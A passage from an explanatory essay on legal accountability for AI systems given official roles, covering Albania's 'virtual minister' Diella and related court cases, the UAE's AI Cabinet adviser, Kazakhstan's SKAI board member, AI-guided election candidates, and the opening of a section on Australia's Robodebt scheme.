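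Another argument supports their side, whether or not they made it. The majority concluded that the clause created no powers or structures and that there was therefore no general rule to review. But an unconstitutional act often fails to create what it sets out to create, which is one reason for a court to annul it. If a clause escaped review because it could not validly do what it appeared to do, the most defective acts would be the least open to review.

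The majority can answer that this clause gave Rama responsibility for establishing and running a virtual minister, which they regarded as a program, and did not purport to create a ministry. If he later issued an act setting up a real ministry headed by a program, with staff and a budget, deputies could challenge that act. This reading of the text is reasonable and answers the complaint about a new ministerial structure fairly well.

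The ruling does much less to answer the complaint about Rama's responsibilities. The majority accepted that the clause could have a legal effect on him, but declined to review that effect because it concerned only him. The Court therefore did not decide whether a President may add to a Prime Minister's duties in this way. According to a headline in 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026), the Court's view is that creating the platform is within the Prime Minister's powers. If so, Rama could have created Diella without a decree, and the clause had little purpose except to put the virtual minister into an official document.

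### Can anyone challenge an empty title?

The deputies were in a difficult position because, to bring their case within letter c or letter e, they had to argue that Diella was a real ministry or a real minister, as the government had advertised it. The easiest defence was to call it a program with a grand name, and the majority took that view. Describing an AI minister this modestly makes it harder for a court to remove the title.

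Many Albanians will have heard the ruling reported as confirmation that Diella holds office, although the statement issued on the day of the decision found no constitutional office-holder behind the name. The news aggregator fax.al shows that Top Channel and several other outlets ran the headline that day that Diella "remains in government", and that the public broadcaster RTSH reported that the AI minister remained part of the government's structure.

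Someone directly affected by a decree has a better chance than a group of deputies. The Constitutional Court of Albania's *Buletini periodik i Gjykates Kushtetuese per periudhen Nentor Dhjetor 2025* (2026), a digest of its recent cases, describes how the removed mayor of Tirana challenged a presidential decree that called local elections. The judges suspended the part that set the date for Tirana. A President's signature therefore does not protect a decree from review, and the Court can single out one part of it. But the mayor had lost his office, and voters were about to elect someone else to it. It is hard to think of anyone who has lost something comparable because Rama calls a program a minister. A firm that loses a tender would challenge the rejection of its bid, and could win without affecting Diella's title.

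The remaining checks are political. A President can refuse to sign such a clause, as Begaj could have done in September 2025. The Assembly could pass a law reserving the titles of public offices for human beings. Both depend on politicians willing to oppose the Prime Minister, whose party has a majority in the Assembly. In practice, then, a title is almost impossible to challenge in Albania as long as it carries no powers.

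The majority could reply that constitutional courts exist to control public power, and that judges who annulled a label without legal effects would be supervising political advertising. Voters can judge for themselves whether a virtual minister is a clever idea or a silly one. The majority could also point out that a victory for the deputies would have achieved little. Rama gave Diella the title in a speech, and he could have kept using it after the Court struck down both clauses. The ruling would mainly have removed the only passages in the decrees that name a human being as responsible for Diella. Rama would still have had to answer for the project as head of the government, but his critics could no longer have cited those passages against him.

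This reasoning is persuasive about the name but less reassuring about what may follow. It rests on the assumption that any real power the title acquires will come through an act that somebody can see and challenge in court. The change could instead be gradual. Officials might come to treat recommendations from "the minister" as instructions, without any decree requiring it, while still signing the decisions themselves. A losing bidder would then receive an ordinary rejection letter with a human signature and might never learn that a program had determined the outcome.

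Such a practice would violate the principle about tools, but someone would have to prove it with facts about how officials use the system. The case was an opportunity to obtain some of those facts. Although the Court had held public hearings on the opposition's complaints about committees and inquiries, it decided the Diella case on the documents, so nobody from the government had to explain in open court which tenders the program had been used in or how often an official had overruled it.

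## Who has answered in practice in Albania: tenders, prosecutions and a lawsuit

In the year after Rama gave Diella its title, prosecutors accused the managers of AKSHI, the agency that runs it, of rigging tenders. An actor sued over Diella's face and voice, and a special court suspended a human minister in the same cabinet. None of these disputes concerned a decision Diella made, but they show who faces legal action in Albania when a public contract or a government project goes wrong. But most failed tenders never reach a prosecutor, so the ordinary complaint procedure matters more to a losing firm.

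### A losing bidder's complaint, step by step

This example is hypothetical, since nobody has publicly identified a tender in which Diella's output led to a firm's exclusion. A ministry invites bids for new computers. One firm submits the lowest bid with a certificate issued under its former name. Diella compares the documents with the tender requirements, fails to match the certificate to the firm and marks the bid as non-compliant. The ministry excludes the bid and accepts a competitor's more expensive one.

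The ministry is the contracting authority, so the exclusion is its decision. A bid evaluation committee examines the offers, and the head of the authority is responsible for the outcome. In a ministry the head is the minister, who can delegate the role to an official. Some of these delegations are public, such as an order that the finance minister, Petrit Malaj, signed on 7 January 2026. It delegates his powers as head of the contracting authority, for all the ministry's tenders, to Florenca Korbi, director of the ministry's General Directorate of Economic and Support Services. The order appears in the 21 January issue of Albania's Official Gazette (Qendra e Botimeve Zyrtare, *Fletorja Zyrtare e Republikës së Shqipërisë*, 2026).

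Other delegations are much narrower. An order of 8 January lets a director at the Territorial Development Agency run small and direct purchases and sign contracts, but only until 30 June. The agriculture minister, who was going abroad, let his deputy sign import documents for three days.

The orders state who receives which powers and from what date. The presidential decrees on Diella specify none of this for tenders. Malaj could not simply sign a similar order for Diella, because the Constitutional Court has ruled that the use of AI cannot transfer public powers. In the example, the firm's exclusion is therefore the act of the minister or of an official like Korbi, even if that person only accepted Diella's score.

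The table shows the firm's route in simplified form.

| Step | Who signs | Who gives reasons | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of the bid | The minister or the delegated official | The ministry | The firm loses the contract |
| Complaint to the ministry | The minister or the delegated official | The ministry | The firm pays to prepare its complaint, and the ministry pays for any new evaluation |
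| Public Procurement Commission | The Commission's members | The ministry defends its decision, then the Commission explains its own | The firm pays to pursue the case, and the ministry pays for any new evaluation |
| Administrative court | The judges | The ministry and the Commission defend their decisions, then the court explains its own | The ministry's budget covers any compensation it owes |

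Deadlines for complaints under the procurement law are counted in days, so the firm needs a usable reason from the start. If the ministry writes only that Diella found the bid non-compliant, the firm does not know which requirement it supposedly failed. Once the ministry mentions the certificate, the firm can point out that it has changed its name, and an official who opens the file can correct the mistake in a few minutes. The mistake is easiest to fix at this stage. But if the official merely runs the documents through Diella again, the firm may get the same error back, now signed by the person who was supposed to check it.

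If the ministry stands by the exclusion, the complaint goes to the Public Procurement Commission. The Open Contracting Partnership, an international organisation that promotes open data on public contracts, describes the Commission as the highest authority in Albanian procurement. The Commission publishes complaints on its website in real time and its decisions in readable and machine-readable form. A lawyer could in principle use these records to find out whether Diella had made the same mistake about company names in several tenders, provided that the firms had complained and the decisions mentioned the software.

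The Commission can see that the ministry was wrong by comparing the certificate with the requirement, without understanding language models. A score for the quality of a design or the credibility of a work plan would be harder to review, because there is no single right answer. The ministry would have to show which criteria Diella had applied and how it had weighted them, and would depend on AKSHI for that information. If AKSHI could not supply it, the ministry could not explain its decision and ought to lose.

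AKSHI has had to defend its own evaluations before the Commission. Vox News' *AKSH in trouble again* (2026) reported in January that a bidder had complained about the evaluation committee's work on a €4.8 million tender for internet services to AKSHI and other public institutions. The Commission had already suspended the tender in December after several operators objected to the tender documents, and had accepted some of their requests. These were ordinary procurement complaints, and AKSHI's connection with an AI minister did not change how the operators brought them.

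The firm's last step is to go to the administrative court. By the time the court rules, the competitor may have delivered the computers, so the firm may have to accept money instead. That money can arrive slowly. The same issue of the Gazette includes the tourism ministry's internal rules for paying final court judgments against it. If the ministry's budget is too small, its lawyers can ask the court to let it pay in instalments from later years' budgets. Taxpayers cover the payment, and the official who signed the exclusion normally pays nothing.

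### The investigation of AKSHI

This procedure starts only if a losing firm complains. In an official statement reported by the newspaper Tirana Times, SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, alleges that a criminal group used intimidation and violence against representatives of competing companies in tenders run by AKSHI. The group allegedly wanted them to withdraw appeals and legal complaints, even ones that could have changed the ranking of the bids, so that companies chosen in advance would win.

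The case became public in December 2025, when the special court for corruption and organised crime ordered measures against senior AKSHI officials. The authorities placed the agency's long-serving director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest, according to a later article in Tirana Times. Three businessmen were also placed under house arrest. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reports that prosecutors accused eight people in all. They suspected two other businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of creating the criminal group, but both men escaped arrest at the time.

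By August 2026, prosecutors were accusing AKSHI officials of taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the journalists' network OCCRP. They also suspected that a technology entrepreneur had been kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. The director, the deputy and two technology company owners faced charges, but prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone, and the investigation was continuing.

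Police arrested Agasi in Durrës on 26 August after a months-long search, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026). Karçanaj, by then the former director, reported to the prosecutors on 6 October, according to Albeu's *Skandali tek AKSHI/ Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* (2026), and again on 12 October. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* said that she was under a court-imposed duty to report and remained under investigation over unequal treatment of bidders and activity within a structured criminal group. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

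ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a report on Diella's first anniversary, focused on this irony. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, went much further and called Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle public money. The known facts do not support that claim. IntelliNews reports that Diella's own development was not among the tenders that the scheme allegedly affected. The allegations do, however, damage the credibility of the agency that would have to vouch for Diella's scores.

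They also suggest that an AI evaluator would have been of limited help. Gazeta Shqip reports that prosecutors suspect officials of shaping the tender criteria to favour particular companies. A program that applies such criteria accurately will choose the favoured company every time. Software that reads bids also cannot protect a businessman from kidnappers. Rama's supporters could reply that a program might compare criteria across hundreds of tenders and flag those that only one firm could meet. That is a sensible use of the technology, but someone outside AKSHI would have to run the program and act on its warnings.

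When firms are too frightened to complain, staff inside the agency may be the only other people who know what happened. On 18 December 2025, the month the AKSHI case became public, Albania adopted a new law on whistleblowing and whistleblower protection, which also appears in the January issue of the Gazette. Such a law is meant to cover witnesses such as an employee who sees a manager alter Diella's scoring rules.

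AKSHI's managers answer individually under criminal law, but Prime Minister Rama is politically responsible for the agency. Tirana Times points out that AKSHI is under his authority. He does not become a suspect merely because his subordinates are suspects, but he still has to explain to the Assembly how the agency chose its suppliers and why he gave one of its products a minister's title.

### Anila Bisha's lawsuit

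Anila Bisha, the actor who provided Diella's face and voice, has brought the only case in this section that concerns the avatar directly. On 11 September 2025, she was watching Rama present his cabinet on television when she saw her likeness introduced as a minister. She told Shehu that she laughed at first and did not understand the consequences. For months afterwards, she said, people addressed her in public as "Minister Diella". When the avatar spoke in the Assembly, she worried about what it would say.

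According to her court filing, Bisha signed a contract in December 2024 that allowed her image and voice to be used for the e-Albania assistant for one year. Her lawyer, Aranit Roshi, argues that the contract did not allow the state to use her likeness for any other product. She sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and the private company that helped produce the avatar. She is seeking €1 million in moral damages, which compensate for non-financial harm.

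Her case rests mainly on data protection. Elton Peppo, who teaches law at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that a person's image and voice count as personal data in Albania, and that using them beyond the agreed purpose or period is a breach. Bisha appears to have an argument on both purpose and period. Helping people find certificates is a different purpose from addressing the Assembly on behalf of the government. A one-year contract signed in December 2024 would have expired by the end of 2025, unless the year began later, and in February 2026 she was still asking the Administrative Court to stop the use of her likeness.

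The government says that Bisha's claim has no basis and that the court must decide. It could argue that Diella remained the portal's assistant and that "minister" was only a label, which is close to what the Constitutional Court later found. That defence would be awkward for a government that had presented Diella to the world as a member of the cabinet. Bisha could also reply, with good reason, that the government used her face for a political speech, and that an actor may object to that whatever the character's legal status.

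The Administrative Court scheduled a hearing for 23 February 2026 on whether to suspend the use of her image and voice until a final ruling. In August, IntelliNews was still describing her allegations and the government's denial, and it reported no judgment. So far, then, the suit has not established that anyone must pay her.

Bisha has sued the bodies that commissioned, built and presented Diella, as well as the Prime Minister. She objects to what "Diella" did with her face, but she has not sued Diella itself, which has no money and cannot appear in court. Suing everyone involved is the usual answer to the problem of many hands, since she need not prove at the outset which defendant decided to turn the help desk into a minister. The defendants can dispute that among themselves. If she wins, it will matter whether the court holds Rama liable in person or as head of the government, because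 he would pay with his own money only if he were liable in person.

### What happened to a human minister

Belinda Balluku was Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Infrastructure and Energy in the cabinet that Rama presented with Diella. About seven weeks later, on 31 October 2025, SPAK announced that it was charging her with violating the equality of participants in public tenders. According to International IDEA's *SPAK indicts Deputy PM Balluku over alleged tender equality violations* (2025), prosecutors alleged that she had manipulated procurement for the Llogara Tunnel, a €190 million project and one of the largest in the country.

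On 19 November the special court suspended her from her duties as a preventive measure, and three days later it decided to continue the suspension. Rama asked the Constitutional Court to annul both decisions, arguing that they violated the separation of powers and the immunity of a member of the Council of Ministers, and that they intruded on the powers of the bodies that propose, appoint and approve ministers. He also asked it to interpret Article 103 of the Constitution as giving ministers all the procedural guarantees that deputies have in criminal cases.

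On 12 December the Constitutional Court of Albania halted the criminal court's suspension until it could decide the case. At a public hearing on 22 January, lawyers represented the Prime Minister, the President and the Assembly, and two prosecutors appeared for SPAK. In Decision no. 8 of 6 February, the Constitutional Court rejected Rama's application and lifted the halt, so the suspension could take effect again after about eight weeks.

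Rama later replaced Balluku. On 16 November 2026 prosecutors sent the case against her and 27 other defendants to the special court, according to Kosova.Today's *SPAK dërgon në gjykatë dosjen ndaj ish-zv kryeministres Balluku* (2026). By then the case covered much more than the tunnel. The prosecutors allege that ten tenders caused more than five billion lek (roughly €50 million) of damage to the state budget, according to BalkanWeb's *Dërgoi për gjykim Belinda Ballukun dhe 27 të pandehurit e tjerë*. They have also seized assets worth €1.8 million. Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026) puts the public contracts involved at €400 million. Balluku has not been convicted, and the trial court has yet to rule.

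The lawsuit over Diella's suspension shows how much some sanctions depend on there being a person to punish. A suspended human minister loses work and influence, but the office remains and someone else can take over its duties. A court order to suspend Diella would in effect be an order to AKSHI, and carrying it out would leave no minister who minded and no office for a successor to fill.

Suspending an official also serves a different purpose from suspending a program. Courts generally suspend accused officials to keep them from influencing witnesses, interfering with evidence or repeating the alleged offence. If a program had rejected the wrong bids, investigators would want officials to stop relying on it, but they would also want an unaltered copy and its records, because deleting the program could destroy the best evidence against whoever had configured it.

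Rama's application was based on the assumption that members of the Council of Ministers need immunity because they have something to lose in a criminal case. House arrest, a criminal conviction and the seizure of personal assets also punish only someone who has something to lose, so none of them would punish Diella. People could correct its output, limit its use or switch it off, but these would be repairs rather than punishments, and a human being would have to order them.

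Human ministers are not easy to hold to account. The case against Balluku took more than a year to get from the announcement of charges to court, and her own Prime Minister fought her suspension. Her case also involves an alleged crime, whereas Diella's most likely failure would be a mistake like the one about the certificate. A human minister who made that mistake would probably face no sanction beyond some embarrassing questions. Still, Balluku could be removed, and she now has to answer in person for her alleged part in ten tenders.

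### The four questions in Albania

Legal power is the easiest of the four to locate. In a tender, the head of the contracting authority holds it, or an official to whom the head has delegated it. Prosecutors are examining how Balluku, a human minister, allegedly used her influence over procurement, and how AKSHI's managers allegedly used theirs. Diella had no legal power over a tender in any of these cases.

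It is also fairly clear that the contracting authority must correct an unlawful exclusion or pay for it. Bisha's suit will test whether the bodies that used her face for Diella must also put things right or pay. Albanian law handles the financial part of the problem best, because ministries and agencies have budgets to pay from.

Sanctions are less certain. Prosecutors can pursue people who rig criteria, take bribes or threaten competitors, and in the past year they have pursued some very senior people. An official who trusts a faulty score in good faith has probably committed no crime. In that case, the ministry can still discipline the official, and the Assembly can question the minister. Some errors will therefore go unpunished, as some did when human committees misread certificates.

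Diella could do the most harm to the duty to explain. The ministry must explain its decision to the firm and the Commission, and Rama must explain Diella to the Assembly, but neither can do so properly without knowing how the system reached its output. The government has said Diella's decisions will be auditable, according to IntelliNews, though it has not fully set out how Diella will oversee tenders. For now, an official defending one of Diella's scores would need to ask AKSHI to explain it, and AKSHI's former director is under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders.

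## AI advisers, board members and candidates in other countries

Albania's Constitutional Court found that Diella, the "virtual minister", holds no public power. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund says that SKAI, an AI system on its board of directors, has a vote. The United Arab Emirates has made another AI system an advisory member of its Cabinet. In 2024 two men, one in Wyoming and one in England, ran for office promising that AI would guide their decisions.

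### An advisory member of the UAE Cabinet

In June 2025, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's Prime Minister and Ruler of Dubai, announced on X that the National Artificial Intelligence System would join the Cabinet, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). He had consulted the President, who approved. From January 2026, the system would be "an advisory member" of the Cabinet, of a ministerial council below it, and of the boards of all federal entities and government companies, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*. Its tasks are to analyse these bodies' decisions in real time and give technical advice.

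The announcement gives the system no vote, and the country's Constitution would make it hard to give it one. Ministers must be citizens, and the Cabinet passes resolutions by a majority of its members. Counting an AI system as a full member would change the number of votes needed for a majority. As an adviser, the system is more like an expert whom ministers invite to meetings and whose advice they are free to ignore.

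The AI system therefore does not change who is responsible for the Cabinet's decisions. Under the Constitution, the Prime Minister and ministers answer collectively to the President and to the Supreme Council, which consists of the rulers of the seven emirates. Each minister also answers personally for their own ministry. The Federal National Council, the country's advisory parliament, cannot vote the government out. Ministers are therefore much less accountable than in a parliamentary democracy, but this was already true before the AI system was introduced. If ministers adopted a bad policy on its advice, the President could dismiss them just as if the advice had come from a consultant.

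By 2026 officials were describing the role as already in place. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* page states that the system "is an advisory member" of federal, ministerial and government company boards. In April the ministerial council became the AI and Development Council. It reviews policies and draft laws and makes recommendations to the Cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*. On those matters, the system advises a body that only advises the Cabinet. But the council also supervises plans and projects that expand the use of AI across the federal government.

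In September 2026, the UAE Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, which consists of 32 specialised AI advisers despite its singular name. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal and make recommendations from "an approved set of inputs and sources", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The announcement names four deputy prime ministers who attended but does not mention the National AI System, so it is unclear whether the new advisers replace it, belong to it or work beside it.

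Whoever approves the inputs has considerable influence over the advice. Omar Al Olama, who became the UAE's minister for AI in 2017, is an obvious person to ask about them. Since June 2026 he has led a new authority for data, AI and digital government that reports directly to the Cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*.

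At the same meeting in September, the Cabinet approved a system "to issue Cabinet decisions", which may matter more than the advisers. It is supported by agentic AI, meaning software that carries out a series of steps without waiting for instructions at each one. The stated aims are continuity and speed, and the system is to work "within a governed framework", which the announcement does not describe. If the software drafts decisions and circulates them for ministers to approve, its role is clerical. If a decision can take effect unless a minister objects in time, ministers have a much smaller part in it, and it is doubtful whether that would satisfy the constitutional rule on majorities. A person harmed by such a decision would want to know whether ministers had approved it or had only failed to object.

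### From observer to director

Company boards in the Gulf had tried a similar arrangement earlier. International Holding Company, a large investment company listed in Abu Dhabi, created the post of "AI Observer" for Aiden Insight, a product of the technology firm G42. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, the lawyer Ospanov (2025) describes how Aiden follows board discussions and offers analysis and recommendations. An observer attends board meetings without being a director, so Aiden raises few questions of company law.

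Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, went further. The fund has $96 billion in assets, and the Government is its sole shareholder. In September 2025 it notified the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that the shareholder had elected SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, as an independent director. The role therefore rests on a formal decision by the body entitled to elect directors, which is more than Diella ever had. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) called SKAI the region's first digital independent board member "with voting rights". The votes would cover strategic, financial and governance decisions, according to Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*

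SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and draws on board decisions going back to 2008. It runs on a supercomputer at Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies. The fund presents this as a security measure because the data stays in the country. But SKAI is nominally an independent director, and it depends on equipment owned by a company in the group that the board oversees. A person who worked for Kazakhtelecom would be unlikely to count as independent.

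SKAI first took part in a board meeting on 17 October 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The official account, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), credits SKAI with a report on purchases from domestic producers, which had risen by 75% in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. The account does not mention SKAI voting.

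One of the figures in the account looks wrong. The account lists 7,227 contracts with 497 producers for 2025, but only 414 contracts with 516 producers for the year before. There cannot normally be fewer contracts than firms holding them. The press office may have mistyped the figure, or the mistake may have come from SKAI. If a human director had presented the figures, a colleague could have asked the director where they came from, but with SKAI the question has to go to whoever prepared its data.

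### What Kazakh company law allows

Under Article 54 of Kazakhstan's law *On joint stock companies*, "an individual only" may sit on a board, and a director may not transfer the functions of the post to anyone else. When an association of minority shareholders asked about this, the fund cited a separate law on the fund, under which the sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov replies that this rule determines who chooses the directors but not who is eligible. The law on the fund also applies general company law wherever it makes no exception, and he finds none on eligibility.

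Ospanov discusses only the risk to later board decisions and avoids calling the appointment unlawful. But his argument strongly suggests that SKAI is not legally a director. If the Government's power to elect members overrode the requirement that they be individuals, the Government could presumably elect a construction company too, which Kazakh domestic law does not permit.

In late August 2026, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page still listed SKAI, after seven people including the chair, Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov. The stock exchange's notice of a change in May, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), refers to a board of "eight people", which matches the fund's list only if SKAI is counted. Four of the seven humans are independent directors, so the fund meets the legal minimum of 30% independent directors without SKAI.

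SKAI's vote could still change a result. Suppose all eight directors attend a vote on buying a stake in a mining company. Four human directors oppose the purchase, while the Prime Minister and two others support it. The purchase would fail four to three without SKAI's vote, but a vote from SKAI in favour would make it a four-four tie. The law lets a company's charter give the chair the deciding vote in a tie, and under such a charter the Prime Minister, as chair, would win against a majority of the human directors.

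At least half of the directors must be present for a meeting to be valid. If SKAI counts as a director, a meeting of three humans and SKAI has four of eight directors present, which is enough. If it doesn't, only three of seven are present, and the meeting has no power to decide anything.

Ospanov raises further problems with absentee voting, in which directors send in ballots instead of meeting. SKAI cannot sign a ballot, so somebody would have to sign for it. People also have to upload its documents and configure its part in meetings. He suggests that a court might treat some of this as delegation, which Article 54 forbids. A more practical danger is that one director or manager could influence how the operators set SKAI up, and so in effect gain a second vote.

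Few people could take any of this to court and, as in Albania, those best placed to object are mostly the people who arranged or accepted the appointment. A shareholder can challenge a board decision that breaks the law and harms its interests, but the only shareholder is the Government, which elected SKAI. A director can sue over a decision taken in breach of procedure, but only if they missed the meeting or voted against the decision. Investors and business partners have neither right under these provisions, although the board decides matters such as large borrowings and share sales. Ospanov advises them to get written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision because SKAI took part.

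### Who pays for a bad decision

Under Article 63 of the company law, directors are liable for losses they cause to the company by their actions or inaction. Directors who voted against the decision are generally exempt, as are those who acted properly on up-to-date information and reasonably believed that the decision would benefit the company. If the mining investment failed, the four human opponents would not be liable, but the three supporters might have to defend themselves. SKAI's vote would have counted as much as any of theirs, but the company could recover nothing from it because it has no assets.

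The supporters could argue that they had relied on SKAI's analysis. This might be a good defence if they had read the analysis, questioned the assumptions and compared it with other evidence. It would be weak if they had simply voted the same way as SKAI, because Article 62 requires every director to exercise "objective independent judgment". In most cases the Government, as shareholder, would also have to start the claim, and it may be reluctant to sue a board chaired by its own Prime Minister.

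The best argument for SKAI is that it never forgets a board paper and has no relatives to favour when awarding contracts. A board could get those benefits by giving all its members access to the program, as many companies do, without counting its output as a vote. Fergana News asked whether the appointment was simply a publicity stunt, and the fund's own material gives some support to that suspicion. Samruk-Kazyna's *Appendix 2 Digitalization*, part of its 2025 annual report, uses the name SKAI for a group-wide "ecosystem" of AI assistants in fields such as human resources and industrial safety, so the name does not refer only to the board member.

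Nurlan Zhakupov, the fund's chief executive and a member of its board, described SKAI's arrival as "a quantum leap". In November 2026 the authorities detained him on suspicion of corruption, and two days later a court ordered him held in custody, according to Время's *Будут под арестом* (2026). Investigators have not disclosed the details, nothing published connects the case with SKAI, and no court has convicted him.

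On 1 December the Government appointed a successor, Zhenis Kassymbek. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that on the same day President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised the fund for corruption, bureaucracy and ineffective boards of directors. He also objected that the fund writes its own procurement rules, makes the purchases and then checks its own compliance. SKAI works from the fund's own documents, so it was never likely to fix that. The Government is to assess the performance of the fund's managers by 31 March 2027 and can cut their pay or replace them. If SKAI were assessed badly, it would be updated or removed from the list.

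### VIC in Cheyenne, Wyoming

In both candidacies of 2024, a person offered to hold a seat for an AI system, whereas in Kazakhstan an AI system itself has a seat that the law appears to reserve for a human being.

Victor Miller filed to run for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and wanted the name VIC on the ballot. VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen, was a chatbot he had built with OpenAI's ChatGPT. He said he had the idea after the city refused his anonymous request for public records, a refusal he believed was illegal. He thought an AI system that knew the rules would not have made that mistake. He promised that VIC would make all the decisions, while he attended the meetings and signed the papers.

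A candidate for mayor must be a qualified elector, meaning a person entitled to vote in the city. Wyoming's Secretary of State, Chuck Gray, objected in a letter to the city clerk that a chatbot is not one. The objection was right but did not keep Miller out of the race, because he was a qualified elector himself. Local officials treated him as the candidate, and his name was on the ballot, so they did not need to decide whether a machine could be mayor or whether a mayor may take advice from one.

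OpenAI caused Miller more trouble than the officials did. It cut off his access to the chatbot under its rules against using its products for political campaigning, and he had to set up another version. If he had won, a private company enforcing its terms of service could have disabled the chatbot that made the mayor's decisions, while Miller remained mayor with a city to run.

He received 327 votes in the primary election of 20 August 2024, about 3% of the total, and was eliminated.

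### AI Steve in Brighton

Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood as an independent in Brighton Pavilion at the British general election of 4 July 2024. His campaign centred on AI Steve, an avatar that answered voters' questions by voice at any hour and collected their suggestions. Neural Voice, a company he chaired, supplied the technology. Local volunteers called "validators" were to score the resulting policies, and Endacott promised to vote in Parliament for those with majority support, even if he disagreed.

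Unlike Miller, who offered to obey a chatbot, Endacott offered to obey his constituents, using software to relay their views to him. The software would still have had considerable influence, because it would have reduced thousands of conversations to a short list of proposals, and voters could not easily have checked whether the summary was fair.

The rule that a candidate must be a person caused officials no difficulty because Endacott himself was nominated. He met the requirements for the British Parliament, whose candidates must be at least 18 and citizens of the United Kingdom, Ireland or a qualifying Commonwealth country. The Electoral Commission, which oversees elections, said that if he won, he would become the member of Parliament, not the avatar. He came last with 179 votes, about 0.3%, and lost the £500 deposit that candidates forfeit if they receive less than 5% of the vote. The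 money was Endacott's, and the avatar could not have been penalized in this way.

### Why a promise to obey an AI changes so little in law

Miller and Endacott offered voters a pledge, which does not transfer legal power. The law gives the powers of a mayor or a member of Parliament to the person elected. Each time that person signs an order or casts a vote, they make a new decision and could have refused. If a mayor signed an unlawful order because a chatbot recommended it, the order would still be unlawful, and the city would have to defend it in court.

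The promise is also unenforceable. If Miller had won and ignored VIC, voters could have accused him of lying, but no court would have ordered him to follow the chatbot. In Britain, the House of Commons resolved in 1947 that its members may not make contracts with outside bodies that limit their freedom of action in Parliament. Voters who wanted the AI system's judgement so that they would not have to trust a politician would have depended entirely on Miller's honesty.

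Such a promise can make decisions about individual people and firms easier to challenge in court. English courts expect the person who holds a power to use their own judgement. In 1970 the High Court quashed a planning decision by the housing minister because he had, in effect, let the agriculture minister decide it. An official who announced in advance that he would always follow a program would give claimants much the same argument. He would also find it hard to say later that he had checked the output and found it convincing.

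An official who follows bad advice in good faith is still answerable for the decision but has probably committed no crime. Courts also cannot punish members of Parliament for how they vote. Endacott would have had that protection with or without AI Steve, but his constituents could have voted him out at the next election for following the avatar or for ignoring it.

### The roles compared

The table sorts these cases, together with Diella, by the role given to the AI system or sought for it.

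| Role | Legal power of the AI system | Formal human holder | Sanction available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser: the UAE's National AI System | None; it makes recommendations | The Prime Minister and ministers, who take the decisions | The President can remove ministers |
| Voting member: SKAI in Kazakhstan | One vote according to the fund, but company law appears to rule this out | Nobody for SKAI's own seat; seven human directors share the board's decisions | A court can annul a decision; human directors can lose their seats or owe damages |
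| Titular minister: Diella in Albania | None, according to the Constitutional Court | Prime Minister Edi Rama | Questions in the Assembly, a no-confidence vote, defeat at an election |
| Candidate: VIC and AI Steve | None, even if the candidate had won | Victor Miller and Steve Endacott, had they won | Defeat at the polls; in office, whatever sanctions apply to any mayor or member of Parliament |

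## Robodebt: ministers and officials after an unlawful automated scheme

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme under which the Australian government, from 2015 to 2019, automatically demanded money back from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The program held no public office, even in name, and used simple arithmetic rather than AI. Nobody could plausibly blame a system too opaque to understand, and investigators could read the emails of the people who had designed and defended the scheme. Even so, the last investigation into those people did not end until March 2026.

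### How averaging created debts

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and recovered overpayments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. The law set a person's benefit separately for each fortnight, so recipients had to report their earnings for each one. Employers, however, reported annual wages to the tax office.

The scheme compared the two sets of figures. If they differed, Human Services told the recipient to go online and explain the difference. If the recipient did not reply or could not explain it, the program divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. It then treated the result as the recipient's real income and issued a debt.

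Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then nothing for the next 13. She claims a benefit only while she is out of work and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in those fortnights. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, so the program counts her as earning A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$700 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

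| Per fortnight | Working half | Idle half |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings the program assumes | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit properly paid | A$0 | A$700 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | A$300 | A$300 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$400 |

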